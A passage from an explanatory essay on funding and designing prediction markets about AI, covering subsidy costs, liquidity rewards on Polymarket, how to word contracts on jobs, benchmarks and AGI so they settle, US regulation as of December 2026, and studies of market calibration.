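The single market maker is very hard to compute, so Moshrefi and colleagues tested a compromise in which separate market makers share information. In a replay of Kalshi's combination bets on 83 basketball games, market makers that shared nothing lost $174,050, while those that shared information made $31.

In Tetlock and Hahn's model, the sponsor, a farmer who wants to know about rainfall, accepts trading losses until another dollar lost would bring in less than a dollar through better decisions. *How AI will save prediction markets* similarly states that a sponsor will fund a market only if the information is worth at least the "minimum viable liquidity", the smallest subsidy that attracts enough informed traders. The hospital example combines this comparison of the information's value and the subsidy with Hanson's point about cost.

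### When the answer is hard to find

The sponsor pays an average of $833 if somebody already has the information or can get it cheaply. But if finding out whether the attacks are coming costs $50,000, perhaps for weeks of testing the new tool against hospital software, nobody will do that research to win an average of $833.

The traders' expected profit equals the sponsor's expected loss, which is 0.0833b. For that to be $50,000, b has to be about $600,000. The largest possible loss then rises to about $966,000, which the sponsor must have available even though the average loss is far lower. Adding the $10,000 for the other tasks brings the expected cost to $60,000, so the market breaks even at L = $1.2 million instead of $217,000.

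So difficulty raises the cost, but importance doesn't. A hospital with $1.2 million at risk and one with $1 billion at risk would need the same research and the same b. An important question can even cost less to answer than a trivial one. Important subjects sometimes need no sponsor. According to *How AI will save prediction markets*, markets on the timing of American and Israeli strikes on Iran reached about $529 million in trading in early 2026.

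The $50,000 may be too low if several people compete. The first to trade collects the reward, and anyone who finishes the same research later finds the price already correct. If two researchers each expect a half chance of being first, b must double before either will start, and the sponsor pays $100,000 for $50,000 of research. Information that somebody already has can also be expensive. An employee of company X may know the release date of model Y, but would want a large reward to risk being fired.

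A sponsor could also settle for less information. In Tetlock and Hahn's model, traders choose how much research to do. When research becomes more expensive, they do less of it, so the price becomes less informative, and the total subsidy can go up or down. In the $50,000 example, however, traders can only do all of the research or none of it.

*Prediction markets aren't magic* argues that a market can produce a good consensus among liars and idiots if the subsidy is large enough, but that it isn't necessarily the cheapest way to gather information. The hospital would probably do better to hire a researcher for $50,000 if it knows whom to hire and can judge the work, since it would not need $966,000 in reserve. Hanson's case for the market is that the sponsor doesn't have to know who the experts are. People choose the questions they think they understand, and those who are wrong about that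 lose money.

### Larger subsidies for larger stakes

The formula doesn't require sponsors to raise b as the stakes rise, but they can. A sponsor with $1 billion at stake (L) has reason to pay for better research than a hospital with $1 million at stake would want, so sponsors may spend more on important subjects.

High stakes are still an advantage. If L becomes ten times as large, a sponsor can keep the same subsidy and get ten times the value. A sensible sponsor would choose a larger subsidy only if the result were even better.

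Here is an example with diminishing returns. Suppose an expected subsidy of s dollars captures the fraction s / (s + $10,000) of the full 0.05L. The first $10,000 captures half of the value, and another $10,000 raises that only to two-thirds. The best subsidy is the one at which the last dollar brings in exactly a dollar of value:

s = √(0.05L × $10,000) − $10,000.

After also subtracting $10,000 for drafting, listing and settling, the results are:

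| Possible loss, L | Best expected subsidy | Value of the forecast | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $12,400 | $27,600 | $5,300 |
| $100 million | $214,000 | $4.78 million | $4.55 million |
| $10 billion | $2.23 million | $498 million | $496 million |

Between the last two rows, the stakes rise a hundredfold and the best subsidy rises about tenfold. The exact numbers depend on the assumed curve, and nobody knows the real one for a market on AI. But on any curve, if a market is worth running, its net value rises with the stakes.

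Tetlock and Hahn find that a sponsor acting alone will probably spend too little. Informed traders hold back some of their trades to get better prices, so the sponsor has to pay them more than their research costs and buys less research as a result. With a very large number of informed traders, the amount of research reaches 79% of the level that would be best for everyone together.

### Costs that can grow with importance

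The formula leaves out some risks that can rise with the importance of the subject, such as legal or political trouble. Hanson wrote in 2003 that anti-gambling laws were probably the main barrier to real-money markets. The Pentagon abandoned its markets on geopolitical risk because of their subject, and a market on AI-enabled attacks might provoke the same reaction. But the link with importance is loose. Sports betting matters little to public policy, yet *How AI will save prediction markets* reports that a Nevada court banned Kalshi's sports contracts and that Arizona filed 20 criminal charges.

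Settling a market can also become more expensive. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a contract on whether Ali Khamenei would cease to be Iran's Supreme Leader. The contract would also pay if something "prevented" him from fulfilling his duties, and the post discusses whether getting stuck in a lift and missing a key meeting would count. Few people will care about such ambiguity in a small market. But if an important subject has drawn in millions of dollars, the losing side has a reason to fight over the wording, and the sponsor may need better drafting and a more elaborate appeal process.

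Manipulation is the most direct argument against keeping b fixed. A company selling security software might push the price up to get the hospital to prepare. If the true chance of attacks is 20% and b is $10,000, pushing the price to 50 cents costs the company $1,927 on average, provided nobody pushes it back. That is cheap if the hospital would then spend 0.3L on preparation, so a larger L may require a larger b.

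These exceptions matter most when the stakes are moderate. If L is $1 million, the forecast is worth $50,000, and one lawsuit could cost more than that. If L is $1 billion, the sponsor could spend $5 million on lawyers and arbitrators and still be about $45 million ahead. Higher stakes would stop being an advantage only if the extra costs grew by at least five cents for every dollar added to L.

### Paying people to post offers

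A sponsor who wants to use the LMSR still needs somewhere to run it. Moshrefi and colleagues note that federal rules prevent American exchanges from taking a side in any trade, so Kalshi can't be the market maker itself. The sponsor can run a trading program through an account on the exchange, or pay other people to supply liquidity.

Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* describes daily payments to traders who leave offers in the order book close to the current midpoint. To qualify, an offer must meet the market's minimum order size and be within its maximum distance from the midpoint. The payments help cover what these traders lose when a better-informed trader accepts their offers.

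*Proposal liquid prediction markets for AI forecasting* asks for $55,000 to apply this to AI, paying rewards of $30 a day on each of ten markets for six months, or about $5,500 per market. The proposal, written by an active Polymarket trader, counts about 25 AI markets on the site and describes most as uninteresting and all as short of liquidity. For example, a market on whether AI would win a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad had rewards of only $5 a day. Polymarket was spending an average of $17,000 a day on rewards across the site, so the proposal would have added less than 2%.

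The proposal's main argument is that the most profitable traders don't bother to research a market in which they can trade only small amounts, even when the price looks wrong. The author expects rewards of $30 a day to increase liquidity significantly, with diminishing returns above that, and suggests starting at perhaps $100 for a few days to get people to notice. Many AI questions should suit the scheme because their probabilities change slowly, so market makers run less risk of losing money on sudden news. The author says it is less clear how much accuracy would improve, and discloses a personal interest, since rewards bring money into a site where the author trades.

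If the hospital's sponsor spent $5,500 on rewards plus the usual $10,000, it would know the total in advance. It would break even at L = $310,000 only if the market delivered the same forecast. With the LMSR, an expected loss of $5,500 would support a b of about $66,000, but the sponsor would need $106,000 in reserve for the worst case.

The LMSR's subsidy goes on average to people who bring information, whereas rewards go to people who post offers, even on days when nobody learns anything. Makers can also withdraw their offers when they expect news, while an LMSR program keeps quoting a price, which makes it useful for following fast-moving events but expensive when the price jumps.

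When the proposal appeared, Polymarket had no formal way for outsiders to fund rewards. It has since opened sponsorship to everyone, as van Haaster reports in *Polymarket Opens the Pipes*. Sponsors' money is added to the exchange's standard rewards, according to TradeInformer's *What are Sponsor Rewards on Polymarket and how do they work?* Sponsors can't withdraw money once they've added it. The proposal depended on the sponsor being able to stop paying if the experiment failed, so a cautious sponsor would now have to add money in small amounts.

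More liquidity does not guarantee a better forecast. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) covers 1.2 billion trades and finds lower forecast errors in markets with wider gaps between buying and selling prices. It attributes this to obscure markets attracting specialists and few casual bettors. A sponsor therefore can't judge success by the gap alone, though the finding doesn't mean that narrowing the gap would make a forecast worse. *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (2026) warns that a market can become easier to trade in on average while becoming harsher for slower or less informed traders.

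Liquidity helps little if nobody has anything to find out, but it helps a lot if informed people are waiting to trade. The simulation in *The Market Is the Reward* shows how much the order of spending can matter. Making liquidity ideal raised the simulation's measure of market performance by 0.37 when the sponsor did it first, but by nothing when everything else was already ideal. Better information added 0.09 when it came first and 0.33 when it came last.

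A Manifold staff member wrote in an online discussion that, in practice, subsidies don't increase activity unless they make a market one of the best trading opportunities available, and that paying to show a market to more people had worked much better. This is one person's account of a play-money site, but it fits the proposal's point about attention. An expected profit of $833 may attract nobody if traders can make more elsewhere for the same effort. The smallest workable subsidy then depends on what other markets offer as well as on the cost of research.

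*Subsidize Real Money Prediction Markets on High Impact Topics* describes a pilot for which Brodey raised $8,000 to test an automated market maker on Polymarket. The pilot put about $6,000 into six markets and had lost about $4,400 when Brodey tallied the results. It generated about $76,000 in trades. About two-thirds of the loss came from a single market on whether Ukraine would cut Russia's land route to Crimea. The one AI market, on the size of GPT-4, received $305 and made about $11. Polymarket also turned down some markets it had agreed to list, because it had come to prefer short questions that could go viral. A larger subsidy might have persuaded Polymarket to list them, so getting a dull but useful question listed can itself cost money.

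## Which AI questions are traded, and how to write ones that settle

Polymarket turned down some questions that Brodey wanted to subsidize because it had come to prefer short ones that could go viral. Most AI contracts on the big exchanges fit that preference, since they concern which company is ahead and what it will release next.

Kalshi's contracts on the best AI model run for a week. Polymarket has offered longer ones, such as "Which company has the best AI model by the end of June?" Kalshi's standard forms for model releases and Elo ratings leave the date blank, so those contracts can run for a month or several years.

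Far more contracts cover company events. Katten and NERA's *Trading On Tomorrow* (2026) reports that one leading platform listed 1,198,210 contracts between October 2020 and May 2026. Of these, 25,767 referred to a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, and about a quarter of those appeared in the first three months of 2026.

Manifold and Metaculus have more room for questions that few people would bet money on. On Manifold, the person who writes a question normally also decides how it settles. Metaculus runs a tournament on how AI will change work, with forecasts of employment and wages in particular occupations. According to a Metaculus employee's comment on Empiricrafting's *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, the tournament offers $30,000 in prizes for accuracy and $5,000 for useful comments, and has a team of paid forecasters from the top 0.2%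 of the site's users.

### How much money is on AI

The Event Horizon newsletter of 28 October 2026 put Kalshi's third-quarter trading at about $142 billion, including some $68 billion in parlays. A parlay pays only if several events all happen, such as three named teams winning. These totals count each contract at the dollar it could pay, although a parlay usually costs much less. Predicted's *How Big Is Kalshi's Combo Parlay Market Really* estimated that $14.0 billion of parlay volume represented only $1.42 billion in cash. At the same ratio, the third quarter's parlays would represent about $7 billion in cash.

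Sports made up 70.3% of Kalshi's volume from its launch to mid-2026, and parlays made up another 16.6%, according to Predicted. Everything else, from elections to AI, shared the remaining 13.1%. Kalshi's and Polymarket's decisions about what to list matter a great deal because the two handled 91% of the industry's $111 billion of trading in the second quarter, as the newsletter Fintech Brainfood reported.

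The best count of the AI share comes from Dan Schwarz, who built Google's current internal prediction market and later worked as Metaculus' chief technology officer. For Asterisk, he went through every market on Kalshi and Polymarket from January 2024 to 8 March 2026. He first removed sports, crypto prices, entertainment and other categories that he considered never useful, which cut about 194,000 markets to 13,500. He then used AI tools to pick out 6,797 that could in principle inform somebody:

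| What the markets could be used for | Markets | Trading |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring risks such as wars and epidemics | 2,821 | $3.8 billion |
| Planning around government policy | 1,710 | $1.42 billion |
| Interpreting the news, for example through recession odds | 1,647 | $1.25 billion |
| Checking claims by political and business leaders | 184 | $173 million |
| Predicting which AI lab will have the top model | Some dozens | $25 million |

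The AI markets took in less than 0.4% of this money. A single policy question, whether the United States would ban TikTok, attracted $145 million, nearly six times as much. Schwarz's figures cover 26 months that ended before the boom of summer 2026, so they aren't directly comparable with Kalshi's third-quarter total. As a rough comparison, Next Event Horizon's *Kalshi Posts Second-Biggest Day Ever* reports that Kalshi handled $700.6 million on one Saturday, more than 92% of it in sports and parlays. The remainder could have been as much as $56 million, which would be about twice what people had staked on the leading AI lab in Schwarz's whole period.

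The broader category of science, technology, engineering and mathematics has a slightly larger share, at about 1.2% of trading according to a 2025 dashboard cited in *How AI will save prediction markets*. Most trading is also short-term. Even among the markets that Schwarz considered potentially useful, most trading was on questions that settle within 90 days.

### What is wrong with "best AI this week"

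Schwarz thinks Kalshi's weekly contracts are too short to inform any decision. He also objects to settling them by Arena's rankings, which reflect votes rather than scores on objective tasks, and writes that AI experts don't consider Arena a credible measure. He concludes that the exchanges run these markets for bettors, but thinks better ones could emerge because it is easy to imagine who would want the information.

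Anyone can look up Arena's rankings, so a contract based on them settles quickly and with little argument, provided the rules state which ranking counts, when it is checked, and what happens in a tie.

The bigger weakness is what "best" means. On the usual Elo scale, if one model's rating is d points above another's, voters should prefer its answer with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 5 points therefore means that voters prefer the leader to the runner-up 50.7% of the time. Few customers would notice the difference, but the contract pays a dollar to people who bet on the leader and nothing to those who bet on the runner-up. The price can swing from 20 cents to 80 while the models remain nearly equal.

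A firm about to sign a two-year agreement with supplier Z could learn more from a contract that pays if Z's best model is within 50 Arena points of the leader at the end of 2028. At a gap of 50 points, voters would prefer the leader 57% of the time, which the firm might tolerate. This contract uses the same source and settles just as easily. If the firm doesn't trust votes as a measure, it could replace Arena with a test of the kind of work it plans to give the model.

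### Four tests for a contract

Empiricrafting proposes that AI labs, large technology companies and donors pay for markets on AI's economic effects. An appendix sets out four tests for a good contract.

The outcome must be verifiable. The post's example of a question that fails this test is "By 2030, will AI have caused Cheerios sales to double?" Even with the sales figures, nobody can observe what sales would have been without AI. The data must also be stable, meaning someone will keep publishing the same figure, measured the same way, until the contract ends, so a number that one company discloses voluntarily is a poor choice.

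The quantity that settles the question should be too large for a trader to manipulate. A person with a few million dollars could distort the sales of a single product or the headcount of a small firm, but not national employment in a major occupation. Enough people must also care about the question to trade on it.

The usual AI questions do about this well:

| Question | Verifiable | Stable | Hard to game | Likely to attract traders |
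|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which company has the best model this week? | Yes | Yes, for a week | No: developers can tune a model to please voters | Yes |
| Will company X release model Y by 31 March? | Yes | Yes | No: X chooses the date | Yes |
| Will any model score 90% on a named benchmark? | Yes, if the rules name who runs the test | Often not | Partly | Sometimes |
| Will employment in a named occupation fall by 10%? | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Doubtful |
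| Will AI take jobs? | No | No | Unclear | Yes |

The last two rows are about the same worry. The vague version would get people talking, while the precise one would settle.

### From "Will AI take jobs?" to a contract

Suppose a college wants a prediction market to help it decide whether to start a course for call-centre staff. The course's first students would graduate in 2028, and the college would drop the plan if it thought the occupation was likely to shrink a lot by then.

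The college first has to choose what to measure. "Jobs" could mean total employment, the unemployment rate, wages, or the number of people in one occupation. National unemployment could stay low while call centres lost most of their staff, so the college should choose the number of customer service representatives.

Next it needs a source, and Empiricrafting recommends the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics, in which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates employment and wages each year for about 830 occupations. The estimates cover the country, states and metropolitan areas. A local figure might suit the college better, but a single large employer could move it, and fewer people would trade on it.

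A threshold turns the number into a yes-or-no event. One contract gives the chance of passing only one threshold, so the college would do better with several. Suppose the price is 45 cents for a fall of at least 5%, 25 cents for at least 10%, and 8 cents for at least 20%. The chance of a fall between 10% and 20% is then 17%, and the college can see how large a fall might be as well as how likely one is.

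The question's date should match the decision's, so this question should use the estimate for May 2028. The bureau normally publishes each year's estimates the following spring, so traders would have to wait until 2029 to be paid. The college needs only the current price, but the long wait will deter some traders.

The rules must also cover the cases in which the source itself lets everyone down. The bureau might revise a figure, publish late, or merge two occupations. The federal list of occupations dates from 2018, and the government updates it about once a decade, so a change before 2029 is quite possible. A workable contract could read:

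> A Yes share pays $1 if the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first published estimate of national employment of customer service representatives for May 2028 is at least 10% below its first published estimate for May 2026, and nothing otherwise. Later revisions do not count. If the bureau merges or splits the occupation, the closest match in its conversion table applies. If the bureau publishes no estimate for May 2028 by 31 December 2029, each Yes share settles at its average price over the 90 days before that date, and each No share receives the rest of the dollar.

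The last sentence matters because a simpler rule, paying 50 cents to each side if the estimate never appeared, would distort the price. Suppose the chance of a 10% fall is one in ten, and there is a one in five chance that the bureau stops publishing the series. Under the simpler rule, a Yes would be worth 0.8 × $0.10 + 0.2 × $0.50, or 18 cents, and a college that read the price as a probability would think a fall almost twice as likely as it is. Settling at the average price avoids this, although somebody might try to push the price during those 90 days.

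### What the precise version leaves out

The contract no longer mentions AI, and employment in call centres could fall because of a recession or because firms moved the work abroad. The college can't tell from a price of 25 cents whether traders expect AI to be responsible for such a fall in nearly every case or in hardly any. AI could also answer half of all calls without reducing employment, if cheaper service led customers to call twice as often.

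This loss hardly matters to the college, which wants to know whether its graduates will find work. A job is equally unavailable to them whether it moved abroad or a chatbot took it over. Empiricrafting similarly argues that if AI is a major influence on employment, forecasts of employment will already include its effects. The loss does matter to a legislator who wants to tax companies for replacing workers with AI, because the case for the tax depends on why the jobs were lost.

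A second contract, on what AI systems can do, could help her. Empiricrafting suggests reading the two kinds of price together. If traders expected rapid progress in AI but little change in employment, they would be implying that companies adopt AI slowly or that it complements their workers. The comparison would rule out some explanations, but it still wouldn't isolate the effect of AI.

The measure also responds slowly because the bureau combines three years of surveys in each estimate, so a sudden drop may take time to show up in full. The bureau publishes these statistics consistently, but it advises caution when comparing years, and they are less suited to tracking change than Empiricrafting suggests by calling them highly stable. A contract on total employment could use monthly figures instead, but it would reveal less about any one occupation.

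The hardest test for the college's contract is attracting enough attention from traders. When Kalshi opened in July 2021, it listed weekly contracts on vaccinations and Covid cases, which had precise numbers and obvious public importance. Schwarz found that they averaged only $8,000 in trading each, which he considers too little to be credible. No hospital system or public health agency seems to have adopted them. Empiricrafting concedes that contracts on unemployment have failed to attract traders so far, but argues that the causes can be fixed. The college might do better to put its question in a tournament with prizes, where forecasters don't need someone to bet against.

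### Benchmarks that stop measuring anything

Empiricrafting calls questions about the best model too coarse and suggests contracts on technical progress instead, including one on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles. Benchmarks seem ideal for settlement because they give each model a score, but that score can stop being informative before the contract ends.

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and its answer key is wrong on 50 of them. A model that answers every question correctly will score 95%. A contract that pays if any model scores 97% would be a bet on whether a model will learn to repeat mistakes in the key. If the test's makers correct the key, the same model's score rises to 100%, and the contract pays even though no model has improved.

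One remedy is to name a version of the test and ignore later ones, which keeps the rules fixed but may leave traders betting on a version that nobody uses any more. The contract also has to state whose run counts, whether the model may use the internet or other tools, and how many attempts it gets. If the question is about what AI will do for customers, the contract should also limit the cost, because a developer who spends $100,000 on computing power may reach a score that an ordinary customer would never see.

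Saturation is harder to fix. Once models score 98% on a test, the test can't separate a good model from a much better one. Elo ratings have no upper limit, but they only compare models with one another, so a rating of 1,600 doesn't show which tasks a model can do. A sponsor who wants a long-range forecast could use several tests of increasing difficulty, or a measure with no natural maximum, such as the cost of completing a fixed set of jobs to a given standard.

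### Rival definitions of AGI

Many people want to know when artificial general intelligence, or AGI, will arrive. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A trader can't look up whether a system meets that definition. Someone would have to list all economically valuable work, compare the system with humans on each item, and decide whether physical work counts.

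Metaculus has tried to define AGI precisely in two questions. The one on "weakly general" AI requires a single system to pass a Loebner Prize-style Turing test, score well on a test of ambiguous pronouns and on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The requirements of the more demanding question include passing a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose the system as a machine, and assembling a model car from instructions. A system might meet the first definition years before the second, so a forecast for "AGI" means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

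These definitions are verifiable in principle, but they are dated. The Loebner Prize contest last ran in 2019, and few developers have a reason to make a general-purpose system play *Montezuma's Revenge* under the stated conditions. An impressive system could fail to settle the question because nobody ran the test.

Combining several conditions also makes the answer harder to use. Suppose each of four conditions has an 80% chance of being met by 2030. The chance of meeting all four is only 41% if they are independent, but 80% if meeting one means meeting them all. A reader who sees a price of 41 cents can't tell whether traders doubt all the conditions a little or one of them a lot. A manufacturer planning for robots cares about the model car and not the exam, so it would learn more from four separate contracts.

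A contract can also pay out if a named company announces that it has achieved AGI. That is easy to verify, but the company controls the outcome, and the price mostly reflects what its publicity and legal departments are likely to do. Steve Wozniak's coffee test, which Empiricrafting also mentions, is more concrete. It requires a machine to go into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, but someone would still have to choose the house, count the attempts and decide whether a person may help by opening the door.

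### When people dispute the outcome

The best-known dispute over wording involved a 2025 Polymarket market on whether Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July, which drew more than $150 million in trading. In late June he attended a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers. The rules relied on a consensus of credible reporting, but many news outlets called the outfit a suit and others disagreed. Polymarket's procedure sent the dispute to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, and the market settled as No.

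Traders could see the same photographs and still disagree, because the rules never defined a suit. Many AI questions carry the same risk. In July 2025 both OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that a model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The competition's coordinators graded DeepMind's answers, while former medallists working for OpenAI graded OpenAI's. The Olympiad gives medals only to human contestants, so neither model won one. A contract on whether "an AI wins a gold medal" could reasonably settle either way. A better one would state the score needed, who must grade the answers, and whether a public announcement is enough.

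Astral Codex Ten expresses little concern about disputed resolutions and suggests that exchanges seem to have handled them as well as possible. That may be fair, but sponsors also need to consider how ambiguous wording distorts the price long before the contract settles.

Suppose an event has a 3% chance of happening, and there is a 5% chance that whoever settles the contract gets the answer wrong. A Yes is then worth

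0.03 × 0.95 + 0.97 × 0.05 = 0.077,

or nearly 8 cents. Most of the price comes from the chance of a mistake. If the event has a 20% chance instead, the same error rate raises the price only to 23 cents. Clear rules therefore matter most for unlikely disasters, which include many of the AI risks that people would most like to forecast. A legislator whose threshold for acting is 5% would act on a price of 8 cents when the true chance is 3%.

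### The law in December 2026

In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates Kalshi as a derivatives exchange. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that a derivative is a contract whose value comes from an underlying asset or variable, such as the price of wheat. In an event contract, the variable is whether the event happens.

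According to Milbank's *CFTC Proposes a Comprehensive Framework for Prediction Markets* (2026), under federal law the CFTC "may determine" that a contract is against the public interest if it involves unlawful conduct, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or similar activity. Under a stricter rule that the CFTC adopted in 2011, exchanges "shall not list" contracts involving these activities.

On 4 December 2026 the commission approved a replacement for its 2011 rule. Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, explains that under the new rule a contract involves a listed activity only if its settlement depends on something happening in that activity. Such a contract will get a public-interest review instead of an automatic ban. The CFTC's proposal for the rule, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), also defined gaming. The new rule takes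 effect 60 days after it is published in the Federal Register, so the 2011 rule will apply until at least February 2027.

Most AI contracts should pass the new test easily, because a model's release, a benchmark score, an employment figure and the passage of a law don't depend on any of the listed activities. An older rule still requires exchanges to avoid contracts that are easy to manipulate, which could be a problem for a question whose outcome one company controls.

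Contracts on the dangers of AI are in a weaker position. Settlement of the hospital's contract depends on a crime, so the contract would probably need a public-interest review, as would one on whether an autonomous weapon kills somebody in a war. The sponsor could argue that a warning helps hospitals protect themselves, but the commission might still refuse the contract, or take longer to decide than the hospital can wait.

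Rewording the question might help, for example by settling the contract on the average price of hospitals' cyber-insurance at the end of the year instead of on a crime. But insurers change their prices for many reasons, so the hospital would learn less about the attacks. The law, like the search for verifiable data, can therefore lead a sponsor to ask a less useful question.

The states are a separate problem because they generally regulate gambling, and many of them consider Kalshi's sports contracts ordinary sports betting. Kalshi and the CFTC reply that federal law takes precedence. In October 2026 the commission proposed writing its claim of "exclusive jurisdiction" into its rules, according to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*.

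The courts disagree. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with Kalshi in April (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Prediction market exec says gambling fight could reach Supreme Court by June*). New Jersey asked the Supreme Court to take the case, as ABC News reported in September (*Why is New Jersey taking the legal battle over prediction markets*, 2026). Ohio, 38 other states and the District of Columbia supported the request (Tupikova, 2026, *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court*). By 9 November, three appeals courts had split two to one, and three petitions were waiting at the Supreme Court (Vladeck, 2026, *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*).

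Some states have already taken Kalshi to court. In late October Utah charged the company and its two founders with felonies, a day after the CFTC sued to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi. California sued on 2 December, four years after its voters rejected two proposals to legalise sports betting (CBS News, *California sues Kalshi, alleging prediction market is running illegal sports betting operation*, 2026). It is seeking $2,500 for each violation, as well as Kalshi's profits in the state (Wilkins, *California Sues Kalshi for Running an Illegal Gambling Operation*, 2026).

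These cases could hurt AI contracts even though they don't target them. Kalshi makes most of its money from sports, and if it lost some of that business, it might be less willing to list dull questions that make no money. A ruling that depends on the bets being about sports would not apply to AI contracts. A broader ruling that state gambling laws apply to event contracts in general could force an exchange to check an AI question against each state's laws.

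On 3 December, as Gayed describes, the CFTC proposed limits on advertising, undisclosed payments to influencers, "risk-free" bonuses, bookmaker-style odds and the use of credit cards. These limits would protect people from gambling more than they can afford, but they would probably also reduce the number of casual traders. Informed traders are attracted partly by the chance to profit from casual traders' losses, so a sponsor might then have to pay a larger subsidy for the same forecast.

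## How accurate market forecasts are, in general and on AI

Casual traders' losses help attract informed traders, but a sponsor benefits only if the resulting prices are accurate. Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, calls prediction markets "quintessential truth machines". Schwarz's study for Asterisk also tested accuracy by comparing prices with outcomes in the 5,703 markets that had settled, out of the 6,797 he considered potentially useful.

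### Whether more trading means better forecasts

A market's price keeps changing, so anyone scoring its accuracy has to choose which price to use. Schwarz used prices from 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement to calculate Brier scores and the average calibration error.

Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, those with more trading were more accurate. This was true on both exchanges, and for both the markets he considered useful and those he considered useless. He found no statistically significant relationship among shorter markets. He suggests that the busiest of these markets may be about entertaining subjects that attract uninformed bettors, or that a few people betting thousands of dollars each may produce most of the volume.

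The result for long markets is encouraging for anyone who wants to subsidize a six-month AI question. But it doesn't prove that the money improves the forecast, because people may trade more on questions when plenty of information is already available.

Trading in useful markets peaked at $534 million a month around the 2024 election and has since fallen to about $466 million. Accuracy stopped improving in early 2025, and the most recent scores are slightly worse, though the difference could be chance. Schwarz groups markets by opening date, so his latest group contains only markets that settled within a few months of opening, which may explain some of the change.

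### What a price of 70 cents has meant

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, examined calibration in more detail, using 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025. For each topic, and for each length of time before settlement, Le fitted the equation

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the price in dollars and P is the probability that a contract at that price pays out. If a is 0 and b is 1, prices match frequencies. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50 cents, and if it is below 1, they are too extreme.

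When a is 0, the correction amounts to raising the odds to the power b. For political contracts on Kalshi between a week and a month before settlement, b was 1.83. A price of 70 cents means odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33 to 1. Raising 2.33 to the power 1.83 gives odds of about 4.7 to 1, or 82%. Applying Le's values of b to the same price in other markets gives:

| Topic on Kalshi | 12 to 24 hours before | 1 week to 1 month before | Over a month before |
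|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 78% | 82% | 81% |
| Sports | 71% | 74% | 81% |
| Cryptocurrency prices | 70% | 72% | 76% |
| Weather | 68% | 73% | 76% |

Le doesn't treat technology as a separate topic, but a contract on an AI law is a political contract. Suppose a company should start preparing for an AI bill if the bill's chance of passing is above 30%. Three weeks before the deadline, the contract's price is 35 cents. If contracts on AI bills behave like other political contracts, the true chance is about 24%, and a company that reads the price as a 35% chance will prepare when it shouldn't.

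The pattern in politics appears on Polymarket too, which makes it more credible. Le also found that the prices of large political trades on Kalshi were further from the right probabilities than those of small ones. This is harder to explain, because economists usually expect large trades to come from informed people. On Polymarket, the result did not hold under stricter tests. Le estimates that about half of the variation in b is statistical noise, so a reader has good reason to correct political prices in general, but less reason to use a separate correction for every topic and week.

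### Long shots

Le left out prices below 5 cents and above 95, where many contracts on AI disasters would trade. Bettors have long tended to lose more on unlikely outcomes than on likely ones, a pattern known as the favourite-longshot bias, which Bürgi and colleagues found on Kalshi. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) points out that a market can beat the polls for months and still have this bias, because good average accuracy can hide errors at the extremes.

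Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, looked for the bias in 588 million Polymarket trades. People who bought contracts below 10 cents lost an average of 19.3 cents per dollar spent, while those who paid 90 cents or more gained 0.83 cents. The loss on long shots reflects only a small error in probability, because these contracts cost about 1.2 cents each on average and paid out just under 1% of the time. The estimate of that loss is also uncertain, since the data are compatible with anything from a 47% loss to an 8% gain.

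The result depends on how one groups the contracts. Polymarket lists a question such as "Which company has the best AI model?" as one event with a separate contract for each company. Long shots lost 6.3% if each contract counts equally, but gained 4.1% if each event does. Overpriced long shots were therefore more common in events with many contracts. Someone reading a list of a dozen companies has more reason to lower the outsiders' implied probabilities than someone reading a single unlikely contract.

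In the technology category, which includes AI, bets on long shots lost an average of about 21% with each contract weighted equally and 19% with each dollar weighted equally, though the second loss could be due to chance. A technology contract priced at 5 cents might therefore have about a 4% chance of paying out.

One explanation is that traders earn little by correcting these prices. If a contract costs 3 cents and is worth 1, a trader who bets No must tie up 97 cents to make 2 cents on average. But buyers' losses on long shots were no smaller in events where Polymarket let traders use the same cash to back several bets, so tied-up money can't be the whole explanation. Inexperience can't be either, since buyers of long shots lost money at every level of experience.

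### Why platforms are hard to compare

Suppose two forecasters both know the true probability of everything they forecast. One answers questions on which that probability is 90% and gets an average Brier score of 0.09. The other answers questions on which it is 50% and gets 0.25, a much worse score, despite making no mistakes.

A fair comparison of forecasting platforms needs the same question, asked at the same time on each. Schwarz found too little overlap to compare Kalshi and Polymarket with Manifold and Metaculus. He concludes that even if the big exchanges are more accurate than older methods, their operators haven't demonstrated it.

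Allensworth (2009), in *Prediction Markets and Law*, cites two direct comparisons in other areas that favour markets. In the week before each presidential election from 1988 to 2000, the Iowa market's forecasts of the vote were within 1.5 percentage points on average, while the polls' average error was over 1.9 points. At Hewlett-Packard, an internal market beat the company's official sales forecasts three quarters of the time.

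Even questions that look identical can differ, as they did for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores on it. Manifold's market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* would settle as Yes if either of the researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Its price was about 40% just before the announcement, down from about 85% earlier, according to comments on *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal*.

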